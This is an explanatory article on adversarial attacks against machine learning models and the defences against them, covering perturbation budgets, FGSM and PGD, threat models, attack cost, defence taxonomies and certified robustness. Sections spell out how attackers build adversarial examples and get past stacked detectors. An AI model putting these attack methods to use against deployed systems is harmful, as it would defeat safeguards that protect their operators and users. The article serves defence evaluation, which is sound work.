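# Layers of defence against adversarial attacks on machine learning models, and what each costs an attacker

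## What an adversarial attack is and how its cost is measured

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine learning model produce a wrong or forbidden output by giving it an input designed for that purpose. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The attacker usually changes an ordinary input so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but some attacks are plainly visible. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign. For language models, the best-known equivalent is the jailbreak, a prompt worded to make the model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse.

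Adversarial attacks predate the rise of deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers had shown adversarial examples against spam filters by 2004, and that in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make them against neural networks.

All these attacks alter only the inputs to a trained model while it is in use. In poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the training data or the model before deployment. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, since the attacker plants a trigger during training and presents it to the model later, so they also require access to the training stage. An attacker without that access has to work through the input. Defenders can respond at the input, on the channel that carries it, in the training data, in the training procedure or in the model's architecture.

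### The perturbation budget

An attacker with no limits has nothing to prove. Anyone can make a classifier answer "dog" by replacing the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore cap the change, and the cap is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, write the condition as

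D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where x is the original input, x′ the altered one and D a measure of the distance between them. The idea is that a change this small leaves the true answer as it was, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake.

Most work on images measures the size of an attacker's change in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of ε lets the attacker change every value at once, each by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few values. A budget means little without its measure, because the two measures allow different changes. For example, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, has 3,072 values. If the attacker changes every value by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ budget, the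 Euclidean length of the change is about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could instead change three values from 0 to 1 and leave the other 3,069 untouched.

Neither measure suits every task. A malware author does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still does its damage and gets past the detector. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect such budgets, and that robustness within a budget does not imply robustness outside it. They defend the budgets as a well-defined exercise, and add that a model that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. That inference is weaker when the attacker cannot set input values directly and has to go through a camera or microphone, and they note that much of the research assumes direct access without saying so.

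### Following the gradient

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each weight slightly. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input slightly to increase the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that needs only one gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

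x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ the model's weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient for each input value, so every value moves up or down by the full ε. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method with ε = 0.25 gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%. That budget is large, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them. Against GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs, a budget of 0.007 was enough to change the predicted label of an example image.

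A linear classifier shows why such small changes do so much. Suppose it takes the 3,072 numbers of the small picture, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker may move each input by 8/255, about 0.031. Moving one input in the direction of its weight's sign adds 0.01 × 0.031, or roughly 0.0003, to the score, which is nothing much. But all 3,072 contributions point the same way, and together they come to about 0.96. With every sign reversed, the score falls by the same amount. A picture that scored a fairly comfortable 0.5 for "cat" now scores −0.46, and the answer is "dog". (This ignores inputs already at the end of their scale, which cannot move further.)

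If the attacker instead picks the signs by coin toss, each input moves as far as before, but the contributions mostly cancel. The shift averages zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Here that is √3,072 × 0.0003, or about 0.017. The aligned change is some 55 times as strong for the same budget under either measure. Goodfellow and colleagues write that, in general, the score of a linear model with n inputs and an average weight size of m can grow by ε × m × n, so adding inputs increases the possible change in the score even when no single input changes more.

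This is also why testing with random noise is a poor guide to safety. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker does not sample at random.

It is less clear how far the linear explanation applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports exact measurements that go against this. An input and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, and the network behaves less linearly along the FGSM direction than along a random one. These findings are consistent with many small aligned changes adding up to a large effect, but not with the assumption that one straight step is best.

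Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption. It takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is normally smaller than ε, and Π stands for projection, which moves the point back to the nearest spot in the permitted region around the original input whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attack as a search for the permitted change that maximises the loss. To see whether PGD was missing much better solutions, they ran it on a few test images from 100,000 random starting points each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better solutions, though isolated ones might exist.

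PGD requires more gradient computations than FGSM. FGSM uses one, while a PGD attack with 20 steps and 10 restarts uses 200.

### Threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without it, we can't tell what a defence has withstood. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides attacks by goal into untargeted ones, which succeed with any wrong label, and targeted ones, which succeed only with a label the attacker chose in advance. A malware author has an even narrower goal, which is to get a malicious program classified as harmless.

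In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers to queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on a substitute model and then uses it on the real target, which often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the particular defence to design the attack.

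Carlini and colleagues use Kerckhoffs' principle to justify assuming that the attacker knows everything. Under this nineteenth-century rule of cryptography, a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a secret, like a cryptographic key, but it should be easy to replace and impossible to work out from the system's outputs. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed quantity added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Carlini and colleagues also see very little value in testing a defence against attackers who are unaware of it, since a defence can stop existing attack tools from working without removing the adversarial examples.

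Results under different threat models are not directly comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns against comparing the success rate of a targeted backdoor with the damage done by an adversarial patch, because the two numbers measure different risks.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Two measures are standard within one threat model. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result within the budget. The two do not always add up to 100%. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly before an attack, and 450 of those 900 after it. Its robust accuracy is 45%, but the attack success rate is 50% if the tester counts only the 900 pictures that the model first classified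 correctly.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and changes no pixel by more than 0.031 (the 8/255 of the worked example). Nobody can check a claim that leaves out any of these parts. They also recommend running several attacks and counting, for each image, the one that does the most harm. If two attacks fool opposite halves of the images, a tester who reports either attack alone gets a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image would bring it to zero.

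Even a careful test tends to overestimate robustness. Finding the worst permitted change exactly usually takes more computing power than anyone has, so testers use the best attack available. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. A failed attack doesn't show that no successful attack exists.

### What an attack costs

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) divides an attacker's capability into knowledge, constraints such as the perturbation budget, and computational effort. A fuller list of what an attack uses has six entries.

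| Unit of cost | How to count it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation size | Largest single change, Euclidean length, number of values altered | Whether anyone would notice or object |
| Compute | Gradient steps, or arithmetic operations | The work of designing the attack |
| Queries | Inputs submitted to the target | Computation between queries |
| Knowledge | Access to weights, architecture, training data, details of the defence | No natural number attaches to it |
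| Time | Machine hours, or an expert's weeks | Differences in hardware and skill |
| Money | Hardware, fees and labour | Changes in price |

An attacker can often use more of one resource to save another. Without the model's weights, which would give the gradient with no queries, an attacker can estimate the gradient from many queries, or spend compute on a substitute model and hope that the attack transfers. A defence that increases the need for one resource may just lead the attacker to use another.

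Security engineers have long called the total the work factor. The IADC Lexicon's *Work Factor* entry defines it as an estimate of the effort or time that an adversary of specified expertise and resources would need to overcome a protective measure. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates it with a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. A person typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer testing a million a second would need less than half a second. Because the same password can take days or a fraction of a second to guess, a defender can interpret the work factor only by comparing it with the attacker's resources.

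They also saw a limit to the idea. An attacker defeats many protections by finding an error in them rather than by trying every possibility, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that search will take. Machine learning has the same problem. A tester can measure how much effort the best attack known today requires, but a new idea may suddenly reduce it. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, and that engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work.

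A success rate at a single fixed budget leaves out most of the information about cost. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two language models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth, but with a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%. The same problem arises with perturbation size. In the linear example, a picture with a score of 0.5 changes label once the budget passes about 4/255, and a picture with a score of 0.1 does so below 1/255, but a test at 8/255 counts both simply as successes. An evaluation can instead report the smallest change that succeeds, or plot the success rate against the budget, as *Risk Under Pressure* does with budgets counted in arithmetic operations.

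Researchers disagree about whether making an attack more expensive makes a defence better. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that computing time doesn't count: if breaking one defence takes a second and breaking another takes ten, the second is no more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues hold that raising attackers' costs could protect a system as well as lowering their success rate would, because real attackers weigh the cost of an attack against its payoff. The first position is surely right about a slowdown from one second to ten, and about testers who stop an attack early and then credit the defence. But it can't be a general rule, because much of cryptography relies on limits to the attacker's computing power, as Mądry and colleagues point out when they restrict their own attacker to gradients. The size of the slowdown matters. Lengthening a password from four letters to twelve adds only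 eight keystrokes for its owner, but a machine making a million guesses a second then needs about 3,000 years to try every password instead of half a second. A slowdown protects a model if it makes the attack cost more than it is worth and the attacker has no cheaper way to achieve the same end.

### What a defence costs

Defences also have drawbacks for the defender, the most visible being lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples made afresh as it learns, usually has this effect. It also takes much more computation, because the defender has to run an attack repeatedly during training. If each training step includes a ten-step PGD attack, that adds ten gradient calculations before every update of the weights. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to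 withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary inputs correctly, and a bigger network costs more to run for as long as it is in service. Defences that clean or screen inputs avoid the extra training but delay every answer, including those to honest users.

Whether a robust model is worth its cost depends on the application. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) weighs the cost of building one against how often attacks are likely, how often they would succeed and how much each resulting error would cost. An error caused by an attacker may be orders of magnitude more expensive than an ordinary one, in which case a robust model can pay for itself. In other cases the attacker can reach the same goal more easily without an adversarial example, so the money spent on robustness brings very little benefit.

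## How surveys and standards sort the defences

A defender can act at five layers: input, channel, training data, training procedure and architecture. This order runs roughly from the outside of the system to the inside, except that an input passes through the channel, such as a camera and a network connection, before anyone can clean it.

| Layer | What the defender changes | When the defender pays | What the attacker must newly learn or do | Example |
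|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Each input, just before the model receives it | At every query | Find a change that survives the cleaning or passes the screen | Compressing a picture as a JPEG |
| Channel | The path that carries inputs in and answers out | At installation, then in slower or less informative service | Make a change that survives the path, or manage with fewer queries and vaguer answers | Returning a label without a confidence score |
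| Training data | The examples in the training set | Once, before or during training | Find the weak points that remain in the retrained model | Adding copies of training pictures with random noise |
| Training procedure | How the model learns from its examples | Once, often heavily, during training | Find a larger or better chosen change | Adversarial training |
| Architecture | The model's structure or internal computation | In design and training, and at every query if the network is bigger | Find a larger change, or adapt the attack to the new structure | Replacing the neurons' activation functions with smoother ones |

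Defences at the input and on the channel leave the model unchanged but add an obstacle that a well-informed attacker has to take into account, for example by searching for a change that still works after compression. Defences in the training data and the training procedure add no separate obstacle, because all their effects end up in the model's weights. A white-box attacker can run unmodified PGD against the new weights, and the defence helps only if the attack then needs a larger change or more steps. Some architectural changes, such as a wider network, can be attacked with the same tools, but a component with no usable gradient forces the attacker to find a way round it.

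The five-layer order is a convention, and published classifications rarely match it. *SAGE* (2025), which presents a system for detecting network intrusions, comes close. It sorts ten defences into adversarial training, training-process modification, robust network design and input preprocessing. It has no class for the channel, and training-process modification covers both data augmentation and some adjustments to architecture. Adding random noise counts as training-process modification if the defender does it during training, and as input preprocessing if the noise is added to inputs once the model is in use.

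### The meanings of "channel"

"Channel" is the least settled of the five names. In the table it means the path to and from the model, including the interface through which customers submit queries. It covers limits on queries and filters on a chatbot's answers.

Communication engineers use "channel" to mean the radio link. *Where to Defend?* (2026) examines semantic communication, in which neural networks transmit the meaning of a message instead of its exact bits. The link in its experiments adds random noise and fading, but the attacker alters only numbers inside the model, at one of three points: after the embedding step that turns words into numbers, after the encoder, or after the "channel encoder", a component that compresses the encoder's 128-dimensional output to 16 dimensions for transmission. Training the system against attacks at the channel encoder is therefore adversarial training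 and adds no defence to the radio link. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026), a survey of the same field, cites many defences first devised for image classifiers, including feature squeezing, which reduces the precision of an input, and Parseval networks, which limit how much each layer can magnify a change.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) models the attacker as an "adversarial channel", a probability distribution p(x′ | x, θ) that gives the chance that an input x arrives as x′ when the model has weights θ. The channel can represent random noise, a one-step gradient attack or PGD, or a random choice among these with fixed probabilities. A channel in this sense is a threat model, so a defence cannot be installed on it.

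Even when "channel" just means the path, channel and input defences can be hard to tell apart. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) counts JPEG compression as an input transformation, which can weaken gradient-based attacks by discarding fine detail within square blocks of the picture. That label is right if the defender compresses each picture before classifying it. If a messaging service compresses the picture on its way, the same process happens on the channel. The attacker faces the same problem, but the defender may not control or even know the compression settings.

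### Sorting by time, object or purpose

*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by the stages of a model's life: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. Pre-training here means preparation before any training begins, not what it usually means for language models. The paper defines each stage by what the defender controls. Before training, the defender can choose the data and the architecture. During training, the defender controls the whole procedure. At inference, when the model is in use, the defender controls only the inputs.

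Sorting by time almost reverses the five-layer order, since architecture comes first and input cleaning last. Wu and colleagues also cover backdoors and weight attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the stored weights of a deployed model. Their post-training and deployment stages deal only with these two kinds of attack, so defences against adversarial examples occupy three of the five stages. Robust architectures belong to pre-training, adversarial training to training, and detection, purification and randomised computation to inference. In their summary table, work on the data before training serves only to remove poisoned examples, so data augmentation has no obvious place. The channel has no obvious place either. The scheme's advantage is that it matches defences to attacks. Wu and colleagues note that adversarial training works against adversarial examples but may fail against a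 backdoor planted through poisoned data, which a defender choosing from a list of layers could easily miss.

Simpler schemes sort defences by what the defender changes. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) has three classes: data-based defences, which use data augmentation in training; model-based defences, which rely on a suitable architecture; and detection-based defences, which add a processing step to spot adversarial inputs. It counts adversarial training as data-based. A step that cleans every input without trying to detect attacks fits none of these classes well. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) puts modified training and modified inputs in one class, on the grounds that neither deals directly with the network. Its other two classes are modified networks and external add-ons. *Advances in adversarial attacks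 and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also uses three classes but gives modified inputs their own. It reviews certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, separately, even though most work by modifying the model.

Other surveys sort defences by purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) calls a defence proactive if it makes the classifier itself more robust, and reactive if it filters out adversarial images before they reach the classifier. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* makes a similar distinction but also counts input transformations as reactive. It calls the reactive defences "empirical" and contrasts them with robust training, which includes adversarial training. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), "empirical" means that a defence has no proof behind it,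 so robust training is one of three empirical approaches, alongside detection and purification. Adversarial training is therefore empirical under the second meaning but not the first, so anyone comparing claims about "empirical defences" across papers has to check which meaning applies.

More classes do not necessarily make a classification more useful. *How Deep Learning Sees the World* (2023) groups defences into six domains, and *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, a survey from July 2026, uses eight classes: training, architecture, detection, transformation, optimization, uncertainty, information theory and hybrids of these. The eight classes are based on different principles. "Architecture-based" refers to where a defence is, "detection-based" to its purpose and "information-theoretic" to the kind of mathematics it uses. A detector that flags inputs on which the model is unsure could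 therefore go under uncertainty or detection, and also under information theory if it has a mathematical argument from that field. Such cases can go in the hybrid class, but a defender learns very little from that label except that several classes apply.

### NIST's classification

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups defences by the attack they are meant to stop. In its 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Two defences that both change the training data can therefore appear in different chapters. Data sanitisation removes suspicious examples from the training set and comes under poisoning, while adversarial training adds examples and comes under evasion, the taxonomy's term for fooling a trained model with altered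 inputs. The 2025 edition also added what NIST describes as an index of attacks and mitigations, with an identifier for each attack, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.025 for black-box evasion.

For evasion, Vassilev and colleagues report that many proposed defences failed against stronger attacks, and they pick out three classes that have proved resilient:

- Adversarial training, despite its cost in accuracy and computation.
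- Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy versions of an input and gives the most likely answer. It can prove robustness against changes of limited Euclidean length, but usually only for some of the test inputs.
- Formal verification, which uses methods from mathematical logic and program analysis to prove that no permitted change alters a network's answer. It scales poorly to large networks and supports only certain arithmetic operations.

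This list can't be turned into a ranking of layers. Two of the three classes are included because they offer proofs, and one of the classes, formal verification, doesn't fit naturally among the five layers. It examines a finished network without changing it, so on its own it doesn't make an attack harder and isn't a defence in the same sense as the others. A defender can use the results to choose between two networks, or train a network so that it is easier to verify, but any added difficulty for the attacker then comes from the choice or the training.

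A defence's absence from the list is also only weak evidence against it. Channel measures such as query limits are not on the list, and they could hardly do well in white-box tests, where the attacker needs no queries. They may still hinder the many attackers who don't have the weights.

In November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, with comments due by 18 December. Its abstract repeats the 2025 one almost word for word and keeps the same arrangement by learning method, life-cycle stage and attacker. The most conspicuous change is that "SI", for superintelligence, replaces "AI" throughout. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, and on ways to mitigate those attacks. It has a new index of these attacks. While the draft is open for comment, the 2025 edition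 and its three resilient classes remain NIST's latest finalised guidance on the subject.

### Defences that fit several layers

Adversarial training is the most important borderline case, because so many comparisons depend on it. Vassilev and colleagues and *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* describe it as augmenting the training data, while Wu and colleagues treat it as a way of training. The descriptions are compatible, but the second is more useful for working out costs. A defender can prepare noisy or rotated pictures in advance, but has to generate adversarial examples during training, because they depend on the model's current weights and go out of date as those weights change.

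With 50,000 training pictures and a ten-step PGD attack, generating one adversarial version of each picture in advance would take 500,000 gradient calculations, while generating new ones on each of 100 training passes would take 50 million. Generating them in advance also gives weaker protection, because the model can learn to handle those particular examples while others still fool it. Adding examples made once by attacking a different model falls between ordinary data augmentation and adversarial training.

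Randomized smoothing belongs to several layers at once. The defender adds noise to each input, which is input processing, and normally trains the model on noisy examples so that it classifies them accurately, which is data augmentation. The defender then takes a vote among the model's answers to many noisy copies of the input, which amounts to building a new classifier around the old one. Classifying the method under any one layer obscures some of the computation it requires. If the vote uses 1,000 noisy copies, each answer takes 1,000 runs of the network, in addition to any training.

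A detector can inspect the input before the model sees it, read the activity of neurons inside the network, or check the output. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, list several detectors under "model modification", including ADNet, although they describe it as a module independent of any particular model. The more important difference between detectors and other defences is what counts as success. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* separates "complete" defences, which aim to recover the right answer, from those that only flag an adversarial input. Suppose a detector rejects 80 of 100 adversarial pictures and the model misclassifies the other 20. The attack success rate is 20%. Robust accuracy is 80% if the tester counts a rejection as correct, and zero if only the right label counts. Rejection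 is often good enough for a login system, which can ask for another photograph, but a driverless car approaching a stop sign still has to decide whether to stop. Vassilev and colleagues report research showing that detection is as hard as building a defence that classifies correctly.

Purification passes each input through a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic data, to try to remove the attacker's change and keep the rest. Whether it counts as preprocessing depends on where the model begins. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) groups AI-based denoising with JPEG compression as input preprocessing, which makes sense if the purifier is a separate program in front of the classifier. But to a white-box attacker, the purifier and the classifier are one longer network. If the defender trains them together, or moves the denoising inside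 the classifier, purification becomes a change of architecture. A purifier can also be part of a certified defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe a form of randomized smoothing that combines a ready-made denoising model with a standard classifier.

The surveys disagree about how to classify defensive distillation. The defender trains a network to reproduce the graded confidence scores of an earlier network instead of right-or-wrong labels. This changes how the network learns and can leave its structure unchanged, so it is a training procedure in the five-layer scheme. But *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) files it under architecture, and *SAGE* under robust network design. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that distillation cut the success of attacks on one network from 95% to below 0.5%, and shrank the gradients used to build the attacks by a factor of 10³⁰. The smaller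 gradients are a reason to be suspicious of the lower success rate, because an attack that follows the gradient may stop working when the gradient nearly vanishes, even if the adversarial examples remain. Changing how distillation is classified wouldn't reveal this problem.

One sensible response is to stop giving each defence a single label. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) instead lists the methods each defence uses: multiple models, fixed or random input transformations, detection, retraining and changes of architecture. It describes its definitions as "not absolute". Some input transformations alter pictures so much that the defender also has to retrain the classifier, and a list of methods can include this extra step, which the label "input-level" leaves out. The paper leaves adversarial training out of its comparison because a defender can combine it with almost any of the defences it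 covers.

### From a list of layers to a layered defence

Classifying defences is most useful for working out who can apply each one. A company that rents a language model over the internet can screen its users' prompts and limit how many they send, but it usually can't change the architecture and has limited control over training at best. The model's developer can do all of these things. Classification also shows roughly when a defender pays for each defence, which matters when choosing between one expensive training run and a small charge on every query.

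A defence's class is a poor guide to its strength. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* reports that random transformations of the input can be effective against weak attacks but are less so against sophisticated ones, so the defence's value depends on the attacker even though its class stays the same. A list of layers also describes a system at only one moment. NIST (2026), announcing a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, argues instead for a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. These activities don't belong to a particular layer because they can involve any of them.

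In a layered defence, an attacker has to get past several obstacles in the same attack. Having a defence at every layer is not enough to achieve this. *SAGE* has a portfolio of ten defences from four categories, but its selector assigns only one to each sample. That may well be a good way to choose a defence, but an attacker whose sample is assigned a weak one doesn't have to get past the other nine.

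When an attacker must get past several defences, the benefit of combining them depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. Suppose two filters each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If the same attacks fool both filters, 10% get through, so the second filter adds expense but no protection.

Defences are also easier to break when the attacker can work on them one at a time. Two four-digit locks have 10,000 combinations each. A burglar who can tell when either lock is open needs at most 20,000 tries, but one who learns nothing until both are open may need 100 million. If a detector returns its own error message, a black-box attacker can learn to pass the detector first and then work on the classifier. A white-box attacker can often avoid guessing by adding the detector's loss to the classifier's and following the gradient of the sum.

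## What mathematical proofs guarantee and rule out

Unlike a test, a proof covers every attack within the perturbation budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it holds however much knowledge or computing time the attacker has and however many queries they make. These proofs usually give a certified radius, a distance around an input within which the model's answer cannot change. To get a different answer, an attacker has to change the input by more than that radius.

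Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so *LiST* (2026), which presents a method for training robust networks, pairs it with the upper bound from real attacks. A certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, a model that confidently misclassifies a picture can still have a certificate for that answer.

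### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides the most widely applicable certificate. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote among the answers. The defender makes each copy by adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. The noise is much larger than any change the certificate covers, so an attacker who makes such a change barely alters the distribution of noisy copies and can't change many votes.

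Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how many votes the classifier can lose when an attacker shifts the input. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" for a share pA of the noisy copies, and the attacker shifts the input by a distance r. The defender knows nothing about the classifier except pA, so the proof has to cover the worst case, which is the classifier that would lose the most "cat" votes. That classifier is linear, and its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's shift.

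Along any single direction the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If a share pA of the copies falls on the "cat" side, the boundary must therefore lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the input. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 0.99 into 2.33. The shift brings the input closer to the boundary by r, so the share for "cat" is at least

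Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ )

By the same argument, the runner-up, which started with a share pB, can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The winner is safe until these two values meet, which happens at

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

R is the certified radius, measured in Euclidean distance. The derivation holds for any classifier architecture and training method. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone.

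With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. The earlier example, a change of 8/255 to every value of a small colour picture, has a length of about 1.74, so the certificate doesn't cover it. At that distance the proof guarantees "cat" only about an eighth of the votes. The attack may still fail, but the proof doesn't rule out its success. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers changes of up to a little over 5/255.

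The gap widens for larger pictures. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 gives a change of length about 6.1. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures remain recognisable under heavier noise, so the defender can raise σ. But more noise lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, their classifier with σ = 0.25 correctly classified about 67% of ordinary pictures, and the one with σ = 1 about 44%.

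### What the vote costs the defender

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on pA. If the model assigns 99,100 of the 100,000 copies to the winning class, the defender can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least about 0.99. This took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture on a graphics card of the time. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a faster estimate, estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

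A defender who needs an answer but no radius can stop at 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds. With so few votes, however, the classifier returned no answer for 12% of ordinary pictures. An attacker can also push the vote close to a tie, so that the classifier returns no answer even though its true answer is still correct.

Using fewer copies also reduces the certified radius, even if the vote is unanimous. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of about 1.35 with 2,000 copies and about 1.91 with 100,000, so using 50 times as many copies increases the radius by roughly 40%.

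Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would take many more noisy copies. The second claim seems overstated, because 100,000 unanimous votes still certify a radius of about 1.82 if the defender cuts the permitted failure rate a thousandfold, to one in a million. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the failure rate.

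A defender can put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier instead of training the classifier on noisy pictures. The proof still holds because it treats the pair as one classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) examined denoisers taken from diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. The denoiser estimates some of the noise wrongly, so the cleaned picture differs from the classifier's training pictures. They searched for the noise that most impaired classification and trained the classifier on the resulting pictures, which increased certified accuracy on three standard image datasets.

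In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee. They replace most of the vote with a simpler rule, such as accepting an answer if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. They use sample pictures to set the threshold so that, on average, the rule accepts an answer changed by an attacker on at most a chosen share of future inputs, here 5%. This takes 51 model runs per picture instead of 2,000, but certifies 56% of pictures instead of 70%. The 5% limit also assumes that the original pictures come from the same source as the samples. An attacker who can choose which picture to alter may pick one on which the rule fails, so this certificate suits a stream of other people's photographs better than a login screen.

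### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant L is the most by which it can magnify a change: moving the input by a distance r moves the output scores by at most L × r. If the defender knows L, one run of the network is enough for a certificate. Let M be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next. In Euclidean length, the certified radius is

R = M / (L√2)

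The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which the leading score falls while another rises. If "cat" scores 3.0, "dog" scores 1.6 and L is 1, the margin is 1.4 and the radius is about 0.99. If L is 100 instead, the radius is 0.0099.

It is hard to get a small L that the defender can prove. *LiST* notes that finding the exact L of a trained network is NP-hard. Multiplying together each layer's constant gives a safe upper limit, but this limit grows quickly with the number of layers. Twenty layers that each magnify by at most 1.5 have a combined limit of about 3,300, which makes the resulting certificate almost useless.

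Designers therefore build networks in which no layer magnifies a change in its input. Orthogonal weight matrices preserve lengths, and common activation functions never increase them, so the product of the layers' magnification bounds stays at 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to impose the constraint. The training loss can penalise weights that stray from it, a formula can convert unrestricted numbers into permitted weights, or the training algorithm can move only among permitted weights. A penalty alone enforces the constraint only approximately. Training must also reward large margins, or the certificates will be valid but cover only tiny perturbations.

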